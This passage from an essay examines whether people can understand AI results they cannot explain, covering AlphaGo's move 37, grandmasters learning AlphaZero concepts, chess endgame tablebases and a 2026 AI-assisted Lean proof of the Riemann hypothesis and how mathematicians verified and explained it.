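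Go players call this kind of move a shoulder hit. Black places a stone diagonally above a white one to press it towards the edge and limit White's territory. Players normally do this on the fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo did it on the fifth, which leaves White an extra row. According to Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, the move seemed to give White territory instead of limiting it.

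Michael Redmond, a professional commentating on the game, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, because he assumed that someone had relayed the move wrongly. Fan Hui, a European champion, had lost 5–0 to an earlier version of AlphaGo and then advised its developers. A Wired report excerpted in The Loop's *The sadness and beauty of watching Google’s AI play Go* (2016) quotes him as saying, "It's not a human move." After about ten seconds, Fan began to see how the stone worked with the 18 before it. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to play his reply.

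AlphaGo used a neural network trained on human games to estimate how likely a person was to choose each move, and it used these estimates to decide which moves to examine first. The network gave move 37 a probability of 1 in 10,000. Google Arts & Culture's page about a film of the match also gives this figure. With 36 stones on the board, about 325 points were empty, so the network rated the move about 30 times less likely than it would be if a person picked an empty point at random. AlphaGo played it because its search, which also drew on millions of games against itself, rated the resulting positions highly.

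Move 37 is much less unusual for today's programs. David Wu, who created the Go program KataGo, reports that a recent version of its network gives the move a weight of about 25% before any search. This isn't directly comparable to the earlier figure, because KataGo's network estimates which moves are good, not which moves people play. But it suggests that a program can find the move without a deep search. Wu adds that the evaluation of the position hardly changes over move 37 and the next few moves, that Lee's reply was fine, and that both players had other moves about equally good. If AlphaGo had been limited to moves that professionals could justify, it would have given up almost nothing at that point.

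### Reasons that came after the result

Go Magic explains that the stone connected distant parts of the board, supported several weak groups at once and prepared later attacks. All of this may be true, but it can't be enough to show why the move was sound, because much the same reasons fit an unsound move. The same article praises Lee's move 78 in game 4 in very similar terms, for activating weaknesses that had seemed irrelevant and linking distant threats into a single idea. Lee won the game, but stronger programs have since shown that move 78 should not have worked. AlphaGo was still comfortably ahead after it and answered it badly.

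A better explanation would tell players when the move would be wrong. If the stone is good because it helps weak groups nearby, it should lose value once those groups are safe. A player could test this by adding a few stones to make the groups safe and running the program again. If she correctly predicts how the evaluation will change, she has understood at least part of the reason.

Wu doubts that anyone could usefully explain move 37 in words. He says the sequences that follow it are not very complicated, but it is hard to judge whether the resulting shapes will help over the next 50 to 100 moves. He thinks that professionals who now have a better feel for such moves got it mostly by practising with programs, not by learning reasons they could state. If so, move 37 is more like the mechanic's judgement of an engine than the delivery route with its millions of comparisons, because people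 have acquired some of the skill without being able to put it into words.

### What professionals took up

Players found it much easier to describe some of AlphaGo's other ideas. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) discusses a new way to invade a corner. Suppose White has a stone near the corner and Black plays at the 3-3 point, three lines in from each edge. In the textbook sequence, Black secures the corner but White gains strong influence over the rest of the board, so players had long considered this invasion unsuitable for the opening. AlphaGo left out some of the usual exchanges, which makes Black's corner slightly less secure but gives White less influence. Black can decide later whether to escape along the side or finish the sequence. By April 2017, at least one professional had tried this in an official game.

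They also describe a game in which AlphaGo played six stones along the second line, despite a Go proverb that doing so leads only to defeat. The stones earned just four points of territory and made White stronger, but they kept White's stones apart, and AlphaGo slowly wore down White's position from both ends. A reader can follow what AlphaGo gained and what it gave up, but it is harder to see why the gain was larger, because nobody can measure influence exactly. The explanation identifies the right considerations but relies on AlphaGo's judgment of how to weigh them.

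Nate Morse, a Go teacher whom the game designer Frank Lantz interviewed in 2026, thinks programs are furthest ahead in this kind of judgement. Morse thinks Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, calculates sequences at least as well as the program KataGo. But Shin Jinseo may read two sequences to the end and still not know whether he is winning by seven points, eight or nine. KataGo evaluates such positions much more accurately. It wins mostly by collecting tiny advantages, often only a fifth of a point, from opponents' moves that no commentator would call mistakes.

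Requiring an explanation for each move can discard many small gains that together make a large one. Suppose a program finds 100 moves in a game that are each 0.15 points better than the move a professional would choose, and nobody can justify any of them. If the gains add up, rejecting all of them loses 15 points, slightly more than the 14 that Morse considers a full stone to be worth. Someone who reviewed the rejected moves one at a time would find no serious loss, because each rejection gives up only 0.15 points.

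Programs have also taught players general principles. Morse says the main lesson was that a player can break off any standard corner sequence early if the rest of the board makes another move more valuable. He also learns by using KataGo to compare alternative moves. For example, he predicts that a different order of moves will gain him half a point, tries it, sees that it loses three points instead, and revises his theory. KataGo gives only the number, so he has to work out the reason himself.

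Weaker players often skip that step. Morse finds them far too confident that a move is right when KataGo rates it highly. Some opening sequences have nearly disappeared from amateur games because players have heard that programs rate them poorly, although many amateurs cannot see what is wrong with these sequences.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether experts can learn from a chess program. They searched the self-taught program AlphaZero for ideas missing from human games and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

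Schut and her colleagues had some reason to think that people could understand AlphaZero's concepts. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) had found that many human chess concepts could be read off the network's internal numbers, even though it had never been trained on human games. Schut and her colleagues wanted to find concepts that people did not already have.

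Each layer of AlphaZero's network turns a chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers represented a concept as a list of weights, one for each number, so that multiplying and adding gives the position a score. To find the weights, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that its search had considered. They required the preferred line to score at least as high at every step:

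v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t.

Here v is the list of weights, and z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's numbers after t moves of the preferred line and of a worse one. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality. Many lists of weights could satisfy these conditions, so they looked for the one with the smallest total size. This tends to set most weights to zero, which leaves a simpler concept.

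The researchers used only positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The later version was 75 rating points stronger, so it would be expected to score about 61% against the earlier one. These positions probably required something AlphaZero learned late in training.

Many of the resulting concepts were useless because they were already familiar or applied to only one position. To filter them, the researchers tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version in fewer than 20% of the relevant positions. They trained the earlier version on some positions that illustrated the concept and then tested it on others. The filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

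The researchers used a second filter to select novel concepts. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. In one late layer, AlphaZero's positions varied in 8,269 independent directions and the human ones in 7,857, which suggests that AlphaZero's games contained something extra. The researchers kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its weights more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human ones. This removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 20 out of every 1,000 concepts would pass both filters.

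The four grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, whom the 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* thanks by name. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, without being told what the concepts were. They then studied AlphaZero's lines for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The preprint lists the scores without the players' names.

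| Grandmaster | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved, but the numbers are small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would have risen about 5% of the time. The study also had no comparison group that trained on ordinary AlphaZero positions, so the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think it is less likely for players who routinely look for unusual ideas. The scores may understate what the grandmasters learned, because after training they often mentioned AlphaZero's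 move in their comments and then chose a different one.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero's move can be explained almost completely in a few sentences. The grandmaster put a bishop on e3, where it helps to control the centre. AlphaZero first put it on g5, where Black can attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. This led to the same position as the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn had advanced to h6. In one later line, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. White then stands better because the pawn's advance has left Black's king vulnerable, but would be losing if the pawn had not moved. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" because it provoked the pawn's advance.

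The concept behind the puzzle was harder to state. Schut and colleagues describe it as something like improving one's own pieces while exploiting the opponent's weaknesses, but they admit that this may miss much of it and that it isn't clear what the examples have in common. The grandmaster who trained on this concept solved none of four puzzles before training and two of four afterwards. The grandmasters had received examples but no verbal explanation, so they may have gained a skill that neither they nor the researchers could put into words.

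Even after seeing the answers, the grandmasters called some plans "not natural" or very hard to spot, and the training did not always work. One concept involved accepting less material in exchange for more space. In a puzzle testing it, AlphaZero advanced a pawn on the edge of the board. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black could use a rook to hold on to the extra material. In AlphaZero's analysis, the rook was badly placed there. The grandmaster had seen Black's reply but judged the resulting position differently. Morse describes a similar difference between people and programs in Go.

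The filters make it hard to estimate how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The researchers kept concepts that another network could learn from examples, so we can infer little from the grandmasters' success about the roughly 98% that the filters removed. Many of those were probably worthless or already familiar. Others may have been real knowledge that is hard to teach, but the study provides no way to count them.

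### Professional Go after 2016

Fan Hui's world ranking rose from 633 to about 300 in the months after he lost to AlphaGo, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, and he said the match had taught him to see things he had not seen before. One player's ranking could rise for many reasons. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) looked for the same effect in more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021.

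Researchers used KataGo to compare a professional Go player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. By this measure, professionals improved comparatively little over 66 years, then sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other strong programs in 2016 and 2017.

The researchers also identified the move at which each game first departed from every earlier game in the data. This point had been coming later because the number of recorded games kept growing, but after 2016 it suddenly came earlier. New moves also became much better. Before the strong programs appeared, new moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' quality index, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, they scored 0.09 points lower.

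Three findings suggest that players did not improve just by memorising the programs' moves. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. By move 21, 99% of games had entered a sequence with no precedent in the data, yet moves 21 to 50 also got better. Players also got better at replying when an opponent had just departed from the program's preferred line.

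Better moves in unfamiliar positions could come from understanding why the programs' moves work or, as Wu suggests, from practising with programs until good moves feel right. The data contain only moves, so they can't separate the two. KataGo is also an imperfect measure of move quality, because many professionals train with it or similar programs. Some of the measured improvement may mean only that they now play more like it. Shin and colleagues also had no comparison group, since every professional lived through the arrival of these programs.

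Memory still matters at the highest level. In 2026 Shin Jinseo played three games against KataGo, starting each with a two-stone advantage, and won two of them. In one win he survived a very complicated corner sequence without a mistake because, Morse says, he had memorised KataGo's answers to it. Morse adds that top professionals generally no longer use most of what they learn from programs when they play each other. He doesn't say why, but one possible reason is that a correct move can still be too difficult for a person to follow up.

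### Perfect play without reasons

In chess positions with very few pieces, an endgame tablebase gives the perfect move, so players don't have to rely on a program's judgement. A computer builds the table by working backwards from checkmate. It lists every position with the chosen pieces and marks those in which Black is in checkmate. It then marks the positions from which White can reach one of these in a single move, then those in which every black move leads to a position already marked as won, and so on until it finds no more. The table then shows how many moves White needs to win from each winning position with best play, and a perfect move for White is one that lowers this number.

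The early tables showed that the stronger side could win more than 90% of positions with two bishops against a knight, or a queen against two knights. Expert players had thought these endings were usually draws.

In 1991 Lewis Stiller found a position with a rook and a knight against two knights in which White wins, but needs 243 moves to force the decisive capture. Peter Karrer and Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, later found that the fastest checkmate takes 262 moves. The Dutch writer and chess player Tim Krabbé played through such solutions and wrote, "It's like being revealed the Meaning of Life, but it's in Estonian." He thought a grandmaster would understand them no better than someone who had learned the game the day before.

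ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions* (2002) points out that in most of these 262 moves the slightest inaccuracy turns the win into a draw. This makes rules of thumb almost useless. Suppose a player had a rule that found a good enough move 99% of the time, and every failure threw away the win. Her chance of winning would be

0.99²⁶² ≈ 7%.

The whole table can be described in a few pages of code: a computer needs only the rules of chess and the backward method to generate every entry. But this description is outside Michie's human window, because using it to find a move takes far more calculation than a person can do.

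Queen against rook leaves far more room for error. In the 1970s Walter Browne, a leading American grandmaster, bet that he could win this ending against Thompson's program, which defended perfectly with the rook. He had 50 moves, because a player may claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Perfect play would have won the rook in 31 moves from his starting position, and no position of this kind needs more. The program defended in ways Browne had not expected, and he failed. After studying the ending, he tried again from a different position and captured the rook on his fiftieth move, at least 19 moves later than necessary. He had learned a method that was good enough to win but far from the table's perfect play.

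Peter Leko, who later played for the world championship, had a similar experience as a boy. In ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales (Material)*, Frederic Friedel recalls that Leko confidently tried to win an ending against a computer and failed. That night he worked out a strategy in his head, and the next morning he played flawlessly and won.

A short rule can identify a long win. Two knights can sometimes beat a lone pawn, but the win may take 115 moves. Alexey Troitsky analysed this ending long before computers could, and André Chéron extended his work. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* reports that tablebases later confirmed much of this work. Troitsky found a line of eight squares, one on each file of the board. If a knight securely blocks the pawn before it has passed this line, the side with the knights can normally win. The line is easy to memorise,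 but carrying out the win is much harder because the rule doesn't give the moves.

Some tablebase moves are surprising but easy to explain. In one composed puzzle, the intended solution ended with Black capturing White's queen, which left White with no legal move and made the game a draw. An eight-piece tablebase showed that Black could have won with either of two moves that don't take the queen. According to ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8-piece tablebases*, refusing to take a queen was so contrary to instinct that nobody had considered it. Yet the reason to look for another move is simple, because taking the queen only draws.

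Two bishops against a knight was harder to explain. The longest wins take 66 moves, many of which look aimless. John Roycroft, an English expert on chess endings, spent a long time in the 1980s studying them with Thompson's database. He could divide the longest wins into stages and describe what White was trying to achieve in some of them. But he didn't manage to turn the database into a complete method that a player could rely on.

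The table below compares the four endings. The lengths are for the longest wins and count moves to checkmate or to the decisive capture.

| Ending | Longest win | What people have been able to use |
|---|---:|---|
| Queen against rook | 31 | A method that a strong player can learn and that wins within 50 moves |
| Two bishops against knight | 66 | A description of some stages, but no complete method |
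| Two knights against pawn | 115 | A short rule for who wins, and long analysis of how |
| Rook and knight against two knights | 262 | No known method |

Nobody has proved that the last ending has no usable rules. Chess writers were already discussing the theory of endings in the sixteenth century, as Stiller describes, but they spent most of their effort on positions that players might meet. Krabbé says the 200-move endings have never occurred in a real game, so few people have had a reason to spend years on them. These endings may have an explanation that nobody has looked for very hard. But Roycroft studied an easier ending closely, with the perfect answer to every position available, and still found only part of an explanation.

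### What would settle the question for games

A convincing study would need to start with a fair sample of moves. Move 37 is famous because it was strange, and Schut and colleagues selected concepts they could teach. Researchers could instead randomly choose 200 positions where a strong Go program and most professionals disagree on the best move, then run the program for much longer to confirm that its move is better. Experts and AI systems would then write the best explanation they could for each move.

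One group of professionals would study the moves with these explanations. A second would study the same moves with only the program's lines and scores, and a third would spend the same time on unrelated positions. All three groups would then be tested on pairs of new positions. A small change to the board would make the program's kind of move right in one position of each pair and wrong in the other, so nobody could do well by simply choosing strange moves.

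If the first group got nearly all the pairs right and clearly did better than the second, people would now be able to explain the programs' moves. If the first two groups did equally well, and both did better than the third, players would have learned from the examples and the reasons would have added nothing. Requiring an explanation would then still reject moves that professionals had learned to play. If none of the groups could tell the positions apart, even the best players would still be unable to explain the moves. Repeating the study five years later with new explanations would show whether they had only needed more time. The same experiment would give even clearer results with chess endings, because a tablebase shows exactly which small changes turn a win into a draw.

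## What mathematicians did with AI proofs nobody could read

Mathematicians who can't follow a proof can sometimes have a computer check every step, whereas Go players who can't follow a program's move have only its estimate that the move is good. Mathematicians may therefore know that a result is correct long before anyone knows why, and they have argued since the 1970s about whether that is enough.

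### The four-colour theorem

In 1976 Appel and Haken announced their computer-assisted proof that any map needs at most four colours. Its plan is easy to follow. If some maps needed five colours, there would be a smallest one, and it would have to contain at least one of the 1,834 arrangements of neighbouring regions that Appel and Haken listed. For each arrangement, the computer checked that a map containing it could not be the smallest, because some smaller map would need five colours too. A smallest map that needs five colours therefore cannot exist, so no map needs five colours.

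Tymoczko objected in 1979 that nobody can survey Appel and Haken's proof, meaning go through it from beginning to end and see that it works. He imagined Martian mathematicians with a genius among them called Simon. Simon gives ordinary proofs at first, but later he announces theorems and says only that he has checked them and the proofs are too long to print. His colleagues accept these too, because they trust him. Tymoczko thought believing Appel and Haken's theorem was much like believing Simon, except that people had better evidence that computers were reliable than the Martians had about Simon.

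Later work removed most of the doubt about whether the theorem was true. In the 1990s Neil Robertson and three colleagues reduced the list to 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in which a proof-checking program verified every step. But after fifty years the proof is still a long list of cases. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, says in an interview summarised in HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* that the theorem still has no conceptually clear proof.

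### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous recent case concerns prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a standard formula estimates 78,628, which is too high by 130. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies that for any x above 2,657 the error is less than

√x ln x / 8π.

At one million, this limit is about 550. Riemann's own version concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and extends to complex numbers s. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and he conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Each of these other zeros adds a wave to the count of primes, and the wave's height grows like x to the power β, where β is the zero's real part. A zero with a larger β would therefore make the primes less regular.

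On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof with the company's AI model Claude. He published a four-page note and Lean code. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that the code has 17.4 million lines in 175,187 files. Someone reading one line every ten seconds for 1,600 hours a year would need about 30 years to finish it.

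Alpöge did not fully understand the proof himself. According to Xataka's *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann, uno de los mayores problemas matemáticos*, his note lists 20 steps between 6 October and 16 November. He chose the direction and the analogies to explore, but Claude was far ahead of him by the end. He admitted he was presenting "a complete argument before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics" (Mint, 2026). According to CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu*, he also described himself as not very experienced with automorphic forms, the highly symmetric functions the proof relies on.

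The note did little to persuade specialists. One told Quanta Magazine's weekly column on AI and mathematics, *Transformation*, that it "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. If those specialists had required an explanation they could follow, they would have had to reject the proof that day.

Many newspapers also reported that a written version would fill 250,000 pages. Alpöge said on 23 November that the figure was a joke and apologised for the reaction, according to Techno-Science's *Hipótesis de Riemann* (2026).

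### What the computers checked

A Lean file contains a statement and instructions for building a proof of it. Lean turns these instructions into a long series of elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. The kernel applies the same checks whether a person or an AI system wrote the instructions, and however muddled they are. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* considers the worry that one computer is checking another's work. Claude, a statistical system, can produce a plausible falsehood, whereas the kernel only applies fixed rules. Programmers have also rewritten the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in the others.

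A correct series of steps can still prove the wrong thing. Alpöge avoided writing his own version of the hypothesis by using the one in Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics in Lean. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that produced it. In ordinary notation, it is roughly:

if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

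The condition s ≠ 1 is there because Lean gives every function a value everywhere, even though the zeta function has no value at 1. A mathematician can read this statement in a minute and then look up the definition of ζ. She has to understand very little of the code to know what the code proves.

The code might also assume something it should have proved. If Alpöge had added the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom, the kernel would have accepted a one-line proof. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) had warned that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. He also described the cruder trick of putting contradictory assumptions before a theorem, which works because anything follows from a contradiction, such as a number being both even and odd. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that the five main theorems in Alpöge's code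 used only Lean's three standard axioms, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*.

Finally, the code might exploit a fault in the checker, so volunteers ran several independent checkers. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. They worked on an exported copy that contained no runnable code, so nothing malicious in the original files could interfere. An independent rebuild on a machine without a network connection produced an identical export of more than 61 billion bytes.

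On 21 November, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof and certified both the statement and the proof as correct. This took one day, whereas a referee checking a major proof by hand might need months. Nobody had to trust Claude, which is an important difference from trusting Simon, but they still had to trust the definitions, the checkers and the computers.

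A public dispute soon tested this. A woman who described herself as a physics graduate student claimed on the day of the announcement that the proof had a serious flaw, and two days after the certification she insisted that the code did not prove the hypothesis. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann* (Singal, 2026) reports that, according to experts, everything has held up. People could assess her claim without understanding the proof, because she needed to show that the statement was wrong, that the code used an extra assumption or that every checker had accepted a bad step.

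Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment. However, when AlphaGo played that move, nobody could certify it, and commentators had to guess how good it was. Mathematicians had no such doubt about the Riemann proof. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto thought it "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understood it yet.

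### What each shorter version explains

The code began to shrink within a week. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published two versions, one of about 300,000 lines and one of about 76,000. The shorter one is less than 0.5% as long as the original, and a person reading a line every ten seconds could finish it in about five weeks. Both versions prove the same five theorems and passed independent checks.

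Lean makes this kind of shortening much safer. Sernau's group could cut a section, run the checker and restore the section if the proof failed, whereas an editor cutting a chapter from a long written proof may remove something essential without noticing. The result also shows that the original length was a poor guide to the argument's difficulty. Alpöge had already admitted that his code contained a lot of unnecessary material.

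A shorter version of the proof was not always easier to follow. Sernau's group wrote the longer version for readability and published a reading guide with it. The leap-year rule had the same problem, since a short rule may take more effort to understand than a long table.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, tried to explain the proof in ordinary mathematical language. He directed three AI systems, Claude, Codex and Gemini, to write a guide, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November. One of its central steps still depended on 13 assumptions that the guide did not prove. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that Rubinstein published a 45-page outline of the new version after Sernau's group had shortened the code.

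| Version | Length | What a reader can learn from it | What is still missing |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Alpöge and Claude, 20 November | 17.4 million lines | That the hypothesis is true | Almost any account of why |
| Rubinstein's guide, 22 November | 265 pages | How much of the argument fits together | Proofs of 13 assumptions |
| Sernau's readable version, 25 November | 300,000 lines | How the formal proof is organised | A full account in ordinary language |
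| Sernau's compact version, 25 November | 76,000 lines | How little of the original code the proof needs | Any concession to the reader |
| Rubinstein's outline, late November | 45 pages | The plan of the shortened proof | Most of the detail |
| Holtz's note, 2 December | 6 pages | Why one bound on primes would be enough | A proof of the bound |

Rubinstein also set out the main argument in 15 steps. Root.cz describes one of its central ideas: building mathematical objects whose divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. As a simple example, a whole number divisible by 1,000 and strictly between −1,000 and 1,000 must be zero.

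Alpöge's note, which thezvi quotes at length, traces his argument back to Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov worked on an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in which the problem is to count the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. He built a polynomial that has every solution as a root, repeated m times. A polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, counting repetitions, so the number of solutions N satisfies

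mN ≤ D, and therefore N ≤ D/m.

If D is 1,000 and each root occurs ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions.

Stepanov's argument gets its repetition from calculus, because a repeated root of a polynomial is also a root of its derivative. Whole numbers have no derivative, so nobody could simply copy his argument for the primes. Alpöge and Claude instead used a chain of "theta lifts", which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Each lift replaces some of the repetition in Stepanov's argument. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 when X is one million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

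This is already a substantial explanation. It connects the proof to a method specialists know, identifies the obstacle and describes the new idea that gets past it. But it doesn't show that 1,000 lifts in a row keep their useful properties, which must be most of the difficulty.

In *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026), Olga Holtz, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, explains a different part. She evaluates a weighted sum over certain primes only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on, and multiplies the value at j⁴ by 4j³, which is roughly the gap to the next fourth power. According to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), she proves that the Riemann hypothesis follows if the resulting average stays below a limit of order T²⁺ᵋ for every positive ε, where T measures how far the average extends.

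Suppose the zeta function had a zero with real part greater than 1/2. The wave from that zero would eventually raise the average above the limit, even if we checked only fourth powers. So if the limit holds, no such zero exists. A specialist can follow this reasoning in an afternoon.

But Holtz does not prove that the limit holds, and she says in her abstract that she does not derive one arithmetic bound. MeteoWeb reports that the proof of the limit remains in the Lean code, along with the chain of theta lifts. Her note therefore leaves out the hard step, as explanations of difficult decisions often do, but she shows readers where the gap is. Holtz wrote the note with help from ChatGPT.

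Other people have tried to cover the whole proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account that lists the steps accepted on trust. Bartosz Naskręcki prepared a 1,155-page version and an interactive map linked to the code, and another project produced 1,687 pages. AI systems did much of the writing, and by the end of November nobody had completed an independent review of these long versions. The Lean checkers had verified only the code, so an error in the prose of these guides would not mean the proof is wrong.

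Length may soon stop being the main obstacle. Tao thought the proof seemed to use the full power of modern work in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands programme, a web of conjectures linking distant parts of mathematics. *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, by the neuroscientist Tony Zador, compares five proofs written in Lean by sorting their files into 35 fields. The Riemann proof was spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. Zador is not a mathematician and sorted the files automatically, so these figures are rough. But they suggest that someone who knows only one or two of those fields might still be unable to follow a much shorter proof without learning the others or working with people who know them.

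### A written proof that failed

At almost the same time as Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, published a 940-page manuscript on his blog and said that people had written it without AI. In it, Alessandro Masullo, a researcher at Stanford University, claimed to have proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the original to a larger family of functions. The mathematician Brian Conrad had spent months examining the manuscript, but many specialists were cautious because an earlier attempt by Masullo had failed. Masullo said the manuscript was far from ready.

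About ninety people then used AI coding agents to translate the manuscript into Lean. McBurnett reports that by 30 November they had found 293 statements that were false as printed, though some may only need a missing condition added. The group also reported a much more serious problem, which was that the whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Each could be proved from the other, so Masullo had in effect assumed what he set out to prove.

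If Alpöge's proof is correct, the disputed step and Masullo's conclusion are both true, but Masullo's manuscript proves neither. A reader who checked only whether the conclusion was right would accept the manuscript, and a reader who found its prose persuasive might accept it too. Translating it into Lean exposed the gap, since the checker doesn't accept a step just because it seems reasonable.

Holtz's note also derives the Riemann hypothesis from a statement it doesn't prove, as she tells the reader. A checked proof of the whole theorem exists elsewhere. Without that proof, her six pages would be an interesting reduction of one unsolved problem to another.

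### A certificate attached to a different argument

A certified result can come with the wrong explanation, as happened with OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. On 8 September 2026, the company released a paper and a Lean proof that a fluid's speed can become infinite in a finite time if an outside force pushes the fluid. Mathematicians thought the paper was worth studying because the Lean code had passed its checks.

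On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge published a study of the paper and the Lean code. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), they found that the code does not correspond to the paper's argument. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, so the theorem is probably true. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

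A mathematician who reads the paper to learn why the fluid's speed becomes infinite may therefore be studying an argument that no checker has verified. This does no harm if the argument is also correct, but if it contains a mistake, she will have false confidence in it because of the certificate. To avoid this, somebody has to match the paper's main steps with the corresponding parts of the code, as Naskręcki did for the Riemann proof.

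Researchers now have a reason to release the code first and explain it later. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) describes Lean in the Navier–Stokes papers as a kind of time-stamp that mathematicians use to claim a theorem before they have written it up in a way people can follow. Once they have the credit, they may be less willing to spend months on the write-up. Hexagon, a new website for mathematical preprints, asks contributors to disclose how much of a paper they understand and how much of it an AI system wrote.

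### From 49 pages to half a page

Experts quickly understood another OpenAI result, a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which the company released in October along with hundreds of other results. The Riemann hypothesis says that every relevant zero of the zeta function has a real part of exactly 1/2. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis says only that these real parts are all below some fixed number less than 1. If that number were 0.9, the fluctuations in the count of primes up to x could grow like x⁰·⁹ instead of x⁰·⁵. At one million, that is about 250,000 instead of 1,000.

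OpenAI's paper was 49 pages long. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University called the company's papers on the subject horribly written and said any mathematical journal would reject them immediately. A few weeks later he said he had summarised the argument in half a page, Superinteressante reports.

A half-page explanation must omit details of a 49-page proof, and it probably relies on much that specialists already know. Even so, specialists seem to have struggled mainly with bad writing, not with an idea beyond human understanding. If they had rejected the result because the paper was unreadable, they would have rejected an argument that one of them could soon explain to the others.

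Mathematicians have lost time to unreadable work before. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page argument that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. The argument had a gap, but most mathematicians never studied it closely enough to notice. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel published a six-page proof.

Radziwiłł had the knowledge and patience to rewrite the quasi-Riemann paper, but others have given up. In August, Youness Lamzouri, who works on related problems, spent two hours on a paper by Claude and decided that it had some merit but was too complicated. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales first asks an AI system for a proof's new ideas and overall plan, then tries to fill in the details himself. If the AI's summary is wrong, he has a good chance of finding out when the details don't fit.

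### Tao's five stages

Tao gave the fullest account of what mathematicians should want from such proofs in a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, four months before Alpöge's announcement. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, starts from the simple goal of solving as many problems as possible. Pursuing only that goal produces many wrong solutions, so he adds checking. Checked solutions may still be incomprehensible, so he adds explanation. He continues until he has five stages:

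- *Generation:* someone finds a proof.
- *Verification:* people or computers confirm that it is correct.
- *Exposition:* someone writes it so that other mathematicians can understand it.
- *Digestion:* the community studies the result, accepts it and uses it in other work.
- *Canonicalization:* mathematicians find the right proof to replace the first one, connect it to neighbouring results and teach it to students.

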